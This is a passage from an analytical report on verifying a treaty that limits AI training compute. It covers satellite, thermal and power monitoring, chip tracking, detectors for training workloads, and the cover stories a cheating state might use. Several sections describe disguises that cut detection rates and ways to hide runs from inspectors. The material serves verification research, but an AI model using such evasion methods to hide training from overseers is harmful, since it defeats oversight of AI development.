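The largest known AI training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing. That run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Developers have probably exceeded that figure since, because the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also counts only models that developers have announced.

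Some assumptions turn this total into a number of chips. Suppose, as before, that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is 40% of 10¹⁵, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose also that it uses 1.4 kW, counting its share of the servers, network and cooling. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

chips needed = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 160,000

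At 1.4 kW each, these chips need about 225 MW. A developer willing to wait a year would need about 40,000 chips and 55 MW.

Proposals for an AI treaty would draw the line in very different places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them. Four named a limit on total training compute above which they would ban a run: one chose 10²⁴ FLOP, one 10²⁵ and two 10²⁷. On the same assumptions, a run at each limit would need:

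| Size of run | Over 90 days | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 chips, 0.45 MW | 80 chips, 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 800 chips, 1.1 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 160,000 chips, 225 MW | 40,000 chips, 55 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 chips, 450 MW | 79,000 chips, 111 MW |

Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, using the 8-bit arithmetic that it believes most frontier training runs now use. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a 90-day run the size of Grok 4's would need about 81,000 H100-equivalents if they still averaged 40% of peak speed. Epoch AI estimates 824 MW of computing equipment for 1,019,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. At that ratio, the run would need about 66 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents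 at a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's chips, so the same run would occupy the whole site.

Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50% to these figures, so the run would draw 80 to 100 MW at Abilene and 200 to 255 MW at Horinger. The 225 MW estimate is therefore about right for Huawei's chips but more than double what the newest American hardware would need.

Epoch AI found that longer training runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A cheating state could use a smaller site by training for longer, but rivals' methods would improve in the meantime and monitors would have more time to notice something.

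### From cooling towers to compute

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a building's cooling equipment indicates how much computing it can support. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts use cooling equipment to estimate computing capacity. They learn of sites from news reports, company announcements and earlier research, then study satellite pictures. Cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation usually distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Permits provide some details that the pictures don't show. For example, American operators normally need an air quality permit for diesel generators, and the application gives their number and capacity.

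The analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate each unit's capacity with a formula they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then calculate IT power, the power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To estimate compute from power, the analysts infer which chips are inside from the owner's known purchases up to the building's opening.

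Epoch AI used this method on Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. At one building, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

This tested the formula well but was a poor guide to how much power the computers use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, lists three operating buildings with about 79 MW of IT power each, far less than seven such towers could cool. Operators often install spare cooling, so a tower count may be closer to an upper limit on power use than a measurement of it.

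The Omaha site has an estimated 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 37 days. Epoch AI lists the user as Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but marks this as speculative. It also estimates that the third building has nearly three times as much compute as the first, although both have the same power. The third opened two years later, so Epoch AI assumes it holds newer chips, which would not be apparent from the roof.

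Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Omaha, that range is about 170 to 330 MW. The top of the range is more than 90 MW above the estimate, and Abilene's newest chips could complete a Grok-sized run in 90 days using less power than that difference. A site with enough extra chips for an entire undeclared run could therefore produce the same estimate as a site without them.

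Analysts can make larger errors when they misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, an implausible figure for a building that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI's database covers 96 sites, mostly in the United States, with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The rest is not necessarily secret, since analysts look for the largest sites first and many smaller ones attract little attention. States would have to give a treaty body a list of their sites, an advantage Epoch AI lacks.

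### Construction is easier to see than computing

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite pictures with other records at two sites, one of which is a data center that the developer Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. A picture from April 3 showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel appeared to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the pictures also showed that its original plan to open by September 2025 was unrealistic.

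The other site is Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The federation's analyst identified a new substation there, about the same size as a neighboring one with a planned capacity of 150 MW, and inferred that it would supply a similar amount. The local utility had announced plans to provide another 150 MW. Photographs also helped enforce permit rules for gas turbines at Colossus. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture that October showed 12.

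Counting turbines worked because the permit limited their number, but nobody can photograph an undeclared training run. The federation's analyst noted that visible-light pictures show only the outside of a building, and that the main sign of activity at a finished building may be vehicles in the parking lot. Pictures taken during construction can reveal a little more, because the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

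The federation's analyst also considered satellites poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about sites above 10 MW, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. They rely on what they acknowledge is a single analysis, in which an image classifier by Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They may disagree partly because they are considering different tasks, since it is easier to recognize a data center in a picture of the right place than to search a whole country for one.

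A cooling tower alone is not enough to identify an AI data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one. A 10 MW AI data center fits into about 2,000 square meters and typically needs large towers or chillers, so it looks odd for its size. But there are several million commercial buildings in that size range, so more than 100,000 of them have cooling towers. A searcher would need more clues, such as the size of the towers and the presence of a substation, before asking anyone to visit.

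Below 10 MW, a data center looks much like other buildings from outside. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of rooftop chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. Satellite images would therefore probably not reveal a year-long training run at the 10²⁵ FLOP limit, which needs only about 1.1 MW.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite pictures are unlikely to show whether a data center is used for AI, and may not always distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

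### Heat from a bitcoin mine

Thermal cameras can show whether a finished site is running. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-supported research team, found that a data center in Atlanta was visibly warmer than its surroundings in images from Landsat 8, a public satellite. A data center may also stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly.

In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a much sharper thermal image, at 3.5 meters per pixel, of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, said that heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. It did not name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* noted that Rockdale is home to the Riot Platforms mine, which uses 700 MW,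 and that the satellite had probably taken the image in 2023.

A site using 700 MW has about three times the power that the 90-day run needs on the original assumptions. But bitcoin mining machines only repeat one simple calculation, so they cannot train an AI model. The thermal image shows the heat from the electricity they use, and it would look much the same if the buildings were full of AI chips. An analyst who knew nothing else about Rockdale could mistake the mine for one of the world's largest AI data centers.

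Cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, as do some data centers, chemical works and refrigerated warehouses. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

A meter on the power line would measure electricity use better than a thermal camera. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating FLOP from a site's energy use. The 90-day run would draw 225 MW for 2,160 hours, or about 486 GWh. A site that used only 100 GWh over those months could not have completed the run on the same hardware, so a low reading can help clear a site of suspicion. A high reading shows only that the site used enough energy for the run.

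Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling. Rapid changes in a site's power use may reveal more about the workload, but detecting them requires much closer monitoring than a satellite can provide. Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training. Without that error rate, nobody can calculate a reliable likelihood ratio for a power reading.

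### Following the chips

Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, so many ports and border crossings have detectors that scan passing trucks and containers. These detectors are imperfect, especially for highly enriched uranium, which is only weakly radioactive. But AI chips give them nothing to detect, because the chips are made of silicon, metal and plastic, like other electronics. An X-ray of a crate would show circuit boards, but a customs officer would have to open the crate and check the markings to learn which chips the boards carried.

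AI chips are much bulkier than highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity of which would fit in a small bag. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 160,000 of these chips would come in 20,000 servers weighing about 2,600 metric tons. But a country with a large computer industry lawfully imports and exports far more than that, so bulk alone would not make the servers stand out.

Sales records are more useful, because few companies can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these processors need. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Each of these companies knows its customers. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*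 (2025), even a classified government program will probably have obtained its chips through traceable channels at some point. Suppliers of transformers, turbines and large cooling units also keep sales records, which could point to an undeclared site much as invoices for growth media pointed to Al Hakam.

The records are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, about six times as many as the 90-day run needs. Nobody has shown that these chips are all in one place or that any are hidden, but the records can't rule out either possibility.

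New chip production is so large that a small discrepancy could also matter. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing capacity to 2 million H100s. About 4% of those chips could carry out the Grok-sized run in 90 days. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large reprocessing plants, although chip inspectors can count items one by one.

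Knowing who bought a chip doesn't reveal how it is used, because cloud companies rent chips to customers, often under secret contracts. Epoch AI tracks sales, owners and users separately, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Many chips were therefore used by others, so an owner with 100,000 chips that no famous laboratory was renting would not necessarily be suspicious.

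Records can also be false, and American chip-smuggling prosecutions suggest that some buyers have lied about where chips were going. After delivery, officials could check that a server was still in the building its buyer had named. Wasil and colleagues cite the US State Department's Blue Lantern program, which checks on exported defense equipment before and after shipment, as a model for chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if monitors could follow every new chip to a declared site, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. Satellite searches would then become less important as older chips wore out. Tracking chips would not show how owners used them at declared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats searching for hidden chips and accounting for known ones as separate tasks. It presents satellite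 pictures and public information as supplements to stronger methods, such as monitoring devices at data centers and interviews with staff.

### Smaller and more scattered runs

As algorithms improve, negotiators would have to keep lowering the treaty's threshold to cover models of the same ability, and monitors would have to look for smaller sites. If the compute needed halved each year, a year-long run that takes 55 MW today would take less than 10 MW in about two and a half years, even with no improvement in chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of declared sites does, because small data centers are hard to tell from other buildings.

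Developers can also spread training over several sites. Connections between distant sites are usually slower than those inside a building, so the software has to exchange less data or tolerate delays. Epoch AI suggests developers might use more clusters for each run if training times stop getting longer. A 225 MW run divided equally among five sites would use 45 MW at each, ignoring any loss of efficiency. Even if satellites found all five, investigators would need network records, operating logs or testimony from someone who had worked on the run to show that the sites had jointly exceeded the threshold.

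## Telling training apart from other computing

Satellites cannot show whether a data center's chips are training a model or answering customers' requests. Instruments close to the chips can often distinguish the two, because training makes thousands of chips work in sync and most other computing does not.

### The rhythm of a training run

A training run repeats one short cycle, often about once a second. Each chip takes its own share of a batch of text, runs the model forward to make predictions, and works backward to find how much each weight contributed to the error. The chips then exchange results over the network so that they all adjust the weights in the same way. No chip can begin the next cycle until the slowest has finished. Power use is therefore high while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange data, when network traffic surges.

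These swings can be very large. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the model Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. When a run that size pauses to exchange results or save its progress, the site's power can fall from near its maximum to 20–25% of it within seconds, and recover just as fast.

User demand for inference rises and falls with the time of day and the day of the week, and requests arrive at irregular moments. Operators don't know how much energy an answer will take until the model has finished writing it. The power draw fluctuates from second to second, but usually without a steady rhythm.

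### Three detection studies

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100, and measured the current about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 came from 17 openly available language models, with a quarter of the recordings made during inference and the rest during one of three kinds of training. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers or leaving the chip idle.

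A classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to categorize new ones, can use these recordings to tell training from inference and non-AI work. It labeled 97% of recordings correctly on language models left out of the fitting data, while labeling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time. The best clue was a brief dip in current at the end of each training cycle, when the chip rewrites the weights. The dip occurs because memory speed limits this step. Inference doesn't rewrite the weights, so it lacks the dip.

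These results come from one chip. The inference recordings covered only part of what a chatbot does, because the models read text but did not write replies.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a way to detect training without a probe, using readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power use, temperature and memory use. The researchers collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to the latest data center models. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. In a separate test, they left each type of chip out of the fitting data in turn, and accuracy on the omitted type was above 99%.

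One argument is that training is hard to disguise because of the energy it uses. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training on a passage of text uses about three times as much energy as running the forward pass alone. A monitor who doesn't know how much text the chip has processed can't apply that ratio directly, but an operator who wants to disguise training still has to account for the extra energy.

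Inspectors might not get close enough to attach probes to chips. A meter on the whole site's electricity supply would be easier to install, but it would measure thousands of chips at once, through equipment that can blur fast changes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether the rhythm of training would still be detectable there, using simulated data because power measurements from whole data centers are proprietary. The training part of the simulation follows a published model in which power drops by about 30% each time the chips exchange data. The researchers built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real measurements.

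In the simulated data center, one main workload used 90% of the peak power and smaller training jobs used the rest. The detector searched for a power rhythm near one cycle a second and followed it if it drifted. It flagged at least 96% of five-minute recordings in which the main workload was training, and 1% of those in which it was inference. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32%, because a second is about the length of one cycle.

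### When the operator tries to hide

All three groups also disguised training and tested whether they could still detect it.

| Study | Source of the readings | Data | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cables | 930 recordings, plus 680 of disguised training | 97% accuracy | 48 to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
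| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings that chips report | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43 to 87% detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole site | Simulated recordings, 200 of each kind | At least 96% detected | 27% of five-minute recordings detected, but 87% of runs within a day |

The figures for the hardest disguises come from tests of detectors that had not been fitted to examples of the disguise being tested. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught every kind of disguise once they added examples of it to the fitting data. A real inspector would not have examples of a method that a government had kept secret.

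Disguises also slowed training down. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69%, and at 69% a 90-day run would take more than nine months. In the data center study, the disguises that worked best needed 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same result, so a 90-day run would take 174 to 330 days on the same chips. But Kimpson and colleagues measured those increases on a very small model, and the increase for a frontier run could be larger or smaller.

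Delays like these would be a problem for a state racing its rival, but a state that mainly wanted secrecy might accept them. It might also escape detection by chance. Of 200 simulated runs that used the best disguise, 13% went undetected for a full day, and the researchers calculated that their test would never flag 25 of the 200.

### Comparing the chips with a declaration

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compares a chip's activity with a declaration of what it is doing, much as nuclear inspectors compare a state's uranium with its declaration. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip and fitted the software only to the declared activities, which were reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The software raised an alarm when the current looked different from those activities, so it needed no examples of forbidden training.

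The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically about three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms from single chips, since a large training run should set off alarms on many chips at once, but nobody has tested this on a cluster.

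The method's accuracy depends on the original recording of the declared work. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the data he fitted the software to but included it when he set the alarm threshold. The software then missed all 188 episodes, with no sign that anything was wrong. Running it on a known sample of training would have exposed that mistake, but Kimpson found other faults in the recording that this check would miss.

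The approach probably works best at a site with a few steady workloads. A cloud company's customers run new programs every day, and each would look like a departure from the declaration until inspectors had recorded it.

### What a detected rhythm proves

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 98.9% of training and 3.06% of other work, so training was about 32 times as likely to be flagged. If inspectors initially thought there was a 5% chance that a site declared for inference was secretly training models, one flag would raise that to about 63%. Further flags from the same chips would add less evidence, since an unusual but innocent program could cause the same error repeatedly.

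The reference case is harder because it allows small training runs and declared large ones. Suppose an innocent site spends 90% of its time on lawful training. The classifier would flag about 89% of its readings, compared with 98.9% at a site busy with an undeclared run. The ratio between these rates falls to about 1.1, so a flag raises suspicion of an undeclared run from 5% to only about 5.5%.

Some computing that isn't training has the same rhythm as training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such workloads, including inference requests that arrived in regular bursts, a non-AI program with a similar cycle and the chips' own power-management system. Their detection rules classified at least 97% of the recordings of each workload as training. Another of the five carried out every step of training and then discarded the result. A finer meter could not distinguish that program from real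 training, because the chips do the same work in both.

The signal also weakens with distance, although the electricity grid carries some fast disturbances beyond the site. According to Mughees and colleagues, a 2025 investigation by the utility Dominion Energy traced an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second in Northern Virginia to a single data center campus. But the electronics that convert power for the chips can cause oscillations too, so finding the campus did not reveal what its chips were computing. Many operators install batteries to protect the grid from sudden swings, which can smooth out the rhythm before it reaches an outside meter. Inspectors could put the meter between the batteries and the chips, but only if the operator let them in.

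The operator controls the software that reports a chip's own readings and could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy would hold under a treaty only if tamper-resistant hardware protected the readings. An inspector's own probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install and guard it, and the operator still decides what the chips do and when.

The rhythm also stops when a training run ends, so an inspector who reached the data center a day later could not measure it. Uranium dust, by contrast, can last for years. A meter can store its readings, but it has to be in place before the run starts.

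### Reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly improve their models with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that consists largely of inference. A model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a program scores them. Software then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely, and the updated model tries again.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its attempts through inference, and developers use the same software for this as they do to serve customers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which writing the attempts took roughly 70%, 85% and more than 90% of the time for each round of training. The paper's own figures were lower, at 49% and 58%, and the share rose as the answers got longer.

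*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes two Cantonese language models, reports that each round of the main reinforcement learning stage for the larger model took a median of 889 seconds, 770 of them spent generating text. A monitor recording the chips for five seconds at a random time would have had roughly a five in six chance of catching them generating text, and even a five-minute recording could have fallen entirely within that phase. The whole stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, about five times as much as the project's other training stages combined, not counting the computing used to train the existing models the project started from.

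Reinforcement learning probably still leaves traces. The developer has to repeatedly copy the updated weights to the chips that generate text, which produces network traffic. Gholipour and colleagues point out that each round also has to wait for its slowest attempts, whereas a chatbot's users don't wait for one another. According to *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), generating text and updating weights place different demands on the chips, so engineers can save energy by running them at different speeds in each phase. A monitor might see the chips alternate slowly between the two phases over many minutes. But the attempts change in length as the model improves, so the pattern would keep shifting. Neither the simulated data center nor Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings included reinforcement learning.

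The treaty would have to say which part of this work counts. An American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a treaty used the same threshold, and a developer spent 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on reinforcement learning, 85% of it on generating text. Counting only the computation that directly updates the weights would put the run at 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold, while counting everything would put it at five times the threshold. Counting everything would better suit a treaty meant to limit powerful models, but inspectors would then have to distinguish text that a model generates for its own training from text that it generates for customers.

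### What remains after the run

After a training run ends, the evidence left behind is mostly files. Logs usually record when the run took place, which chips it used and how the model's errors fell over time. An inspector could answer most questions from a complete and accurate log, but its owner can edit or delete it, and some developers may not have a complete one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily disclose or even track the exact compute they use, and that they could claim to have spread it over several models or wasted much of it.

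Such a claim could be true. In the Cantonese project, the main reinforcement learning stage for the same finished models took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 if failed attempts count. A treaty would need a rule on whether to count failed attempts, and an inspector who had only the finished models could not tell how many there had been.

Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during a run, are better evidence. Baker and colleagues describe a check in which an inspector picks two neighboring checkpoints at random and repeats the training between them. If the result matches, the developer's account of that stretch is more credible. The check does not fully carry over to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data during training. The inspector also needs the checkpoints, data and code, which a state will supply for a run it has declared. The checkpoints of an undeclared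 run would help only if an inspector or a defector found them.

The finished weights are the one thing a cheating state has to keep, because they are the reason for the run. They can fit on a few storage drives, and the state can move them to another building. They also contain no count of the steps that produced them. For a simple model that uses all its weights on every token (a word or a piece of one), the compute is roughly:

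training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 17 trillion tokens and about 10²⁶ FLOP to train on 170 trillion. An inspector can read the number of weights from the model's file, but the file is the same size in both cases, so its size doesn't show how much computation the training took.

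The second model would probably perform better, so inspectors could test its abilities and estimate the compute from the results. But the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that later models matched the abilities of earlier ones with 2 to 400 times less training compute, though it describes this way of measuring progress as quite unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-5 used about 10²⁶, and a treaty limit between the two would forbid Grok 4 and allow GPT-5. A developer can also get better answers by letting a model use more compute on each one, so a strong test result may not come from a larger training run.

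Electricity records come closest to a physical measure of compute, since every operation uses some energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a perfect power record could rule out. They found that one operation on Nvidia's A100 chip used between about 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format and the values in the calculation, so the same amount of electricity can correspond to very different amounts of arithmetic.

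In the worst case, the power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because some formats run faster than others. It is an upper limit, but the researchers showed that at least 0.41 was possible. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 0.059 with the strictest controls. Even that could be too much at a large site. If the same fraction held for 160,000 H100s over 90 days, it would allow about 7 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, seven times the 10²⁵ FLOP limit in one treaty proposal.

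Enrichment changes the isotopic makeup of uranium, so a laboratory can measure it without the operator's records. The amount of compute used to train a model can't be measured from the finished model in the same way, because an efficient developer and a wasteful one can get the same result with different amounts. Laboratories can also date plutonium by the americium that builds up in it, but model weights contain nothing similar, and anyone can change the date on a file.

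Nuclear inspectors cannot tell from isotopes alone how much material there is, so they also need material accountancy. A compute threshold limits the amount of computing used for training, so even with a perfect test for training, inspectors would still have to work out how much computing it had used.

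## How the value of a cover story changes

A state that secretly trains a forbidden AI model has less to explain than one that secretly enriches uranium, because its site looks like any legitimate company's and contains no dust that would reveal the work done there.

A cover story may have to account for a site's existence, size, purpose, staff, and funding. It can be convincing about most of these and still fail on one. Iraq's claim that Al Hakam made animal feed gave the site a believable purpose but could not explain the 39 tons of growth media.

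### Stories that must survive a sample

Suppose a state says that a suspected enrichment site is used to clean carpets, as Iranian media said of Turquzabad. In the earlier example, a swab raised a 5% suspicion to 96% if it picked up an enriched particle and lowered it to 2.6% if it did not. The two results are equally likely for a guilty state, so suspicion after the swab averages 49%. A swab of an innocent state's site almost always finds no enriched particle.

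If a country with a big AI industry says one of its data centers serves customers, photographs and power readings will fit that story about equally well whether it is true or false. They therefore give little reason to become more or less suspicious.

| | Average suspicion if the state is guilty | Average suspicion if it is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment site, after a swab | 49% | 2.7% |
| Data center, after observation from outside | about 5% | about 5% |

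With these invented numbers, a cheating state does far better with chips than with centrifuges, while an honest state does somewhat worse. The first row assumes that the state lets inspectors take the swab, which Iran delayed for months at Kalaye Electric.

A cover story takes little effort for the owner of a data center, because analysts would assume that the data center had customers even if the owner said nothing. The owner only has to repeat what every cloud company says. A state caught with enriched uranium particles needs a specific excuse, such as contaminated parts from abroad, and investigators can check that excuse against other people's records and equipment.

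A cover story may also be mostly true. A 90-day training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 160,000 H100s, or 16% of the chips at a site with a million of them. If the other 84% processed customers' requests, the owner could show visitors real customers, invoices and staff, and would have to lie only about the training run.

### Volpe's argument

In 2019 Tristan Volpe, writing about 3D printing in nuclear programs, explained how a new technology can help deceivers. He started from the security dilemma, the standard idea in international relations that when a state arms to make itself safer, its neighbors feel less safe and may arm in response. The dilemma eases if the neighbors can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Volpe applied the same reasoning to technology with both civilian and military uses.

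Volpe argues that a technology matters only if it lets someone build a bomb more easily, quickly or secretly. If it does, the danger depends on whether outsiders can still tell an energy program from a weapons program. 3D printing could make that harder. A conventional factory's molds and special tools reveal what it produces, whereas a printer's output depends on a digital file. Volpe repeats a hypothetical case in which an inspector finds a file for printing a plutonium sphere and the company calls it an experiment.

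Volpe expects deceivers to do best when civilian and military investment are hard, but not impossible, to tell apart. A weapons program can then pass for an energy program and delay a confrontation, while honest programs struggle to convince anyone. If outsiders could not tell the two apart at all, he expects every investment would alarm the neighbors, even an honest one, so a cover story would calm no one.

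Technology can also make deception harder. Volpe counted the spread of light-water reactors, the usual kind in power stations, among the changes that gave states a way to show peaceful intent. He also thought data from 3D printers might help suppliers and inspectors track what factories make.

Volpe offered this as a theory and did not test it, because there was little public evidence on 3D printing in weapons programs. He mentioned AI only in passing, but the reasoning carries over fairly well, because software determines what an AI chip produces, as it does for a 3D printer. A data center with only slow connections between its chips would be a rough counterpart to the light-water reactor. It could answer customers' requests but would be awkward to use for a large training run, so an honest state might choose to build one.

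### What the books would have to show

An AI cover story still has to agree with records that other people keep.

| What outsiders may notice | What the owner can say | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The site exists | The country needs computing | Little, in a country with a big AI industry |
| Its size | Demand is growing | Chip purchases far beyond what customers use |
| Its purpose | It serves customers | Accounts, user numbers, the rhythm of the chips' power use |
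| Its staff | They maintain commercial products | An employee who describes the run |
| Its spending | Investors expect a profit | Lenders, auditors, suppliers |

Revenue is the most obvious problem. A 90-day run on 160,000 H100s uses about 346 million chip-hours. At a rental price of roughly $2 per chip-hour, an operator who claimed to have rented out the chips would need to show about $690 million in income.

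The operator would also need users. Suppose it claims that the chips spent those 90 days running a model with 100 billion weights, which needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token. The 5 × 10²⁶ operations would be enough for about 28 trillion tokens a day, or 10,000 tokens each for 2.8 billion people. Chips usually do much less arithmetic per second when they write answers than when they train, so the number of users needed might be a tenth of that. Customers who use models to write software also get through far more text than people who chat, which would reduce the number further, but even 30 million daily users would be hard to invent.

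The power bill would contradict an owner who claimed that the site was half empty, but not one who lied only about the workload, because a total of 486 GWh doesn't show what the chips were doing.

A careful cheat would avoid inventing customers. The reference case permits small training runs, and AI companies run many experiments, so the owner could say that the chips spent the 90 days on thousands of its own small tests. Because no outsider pays for such tests or uses the results, investigators would need the company's internal records, or someone who worked there, to disprove the claim. A government could also pose as the customer and pay the bill from a secret budget.

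Any member of staff could still contradict the story. If each of 500 people who knew about a run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disclosing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disclosure that year would be about 39%. With 50 people, it would be about 5%.

The rate of disclosure in a closed state may be much lower. Biopreparat, the front for the Soviet germ weapons program, employed about 30,000 people at its height, according to Ken Alibek. Even if it averaged only 10,000 over the 15 years or so before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, that is one defector of his importance per 150,000 years of work. At that rate, a project of 500 people would have about a 0.3% chance of a disclosure each year. But many Biopreparat employees knew only their own part of the program, and they could not easily leave the country or change employers, whereas AI engineers often can,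 at least in the United States.

### False customers for smuggled chips

American chip-smuggling cases show how such cover stories fail. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so anyone diverting them there has to name a buyer in another country.

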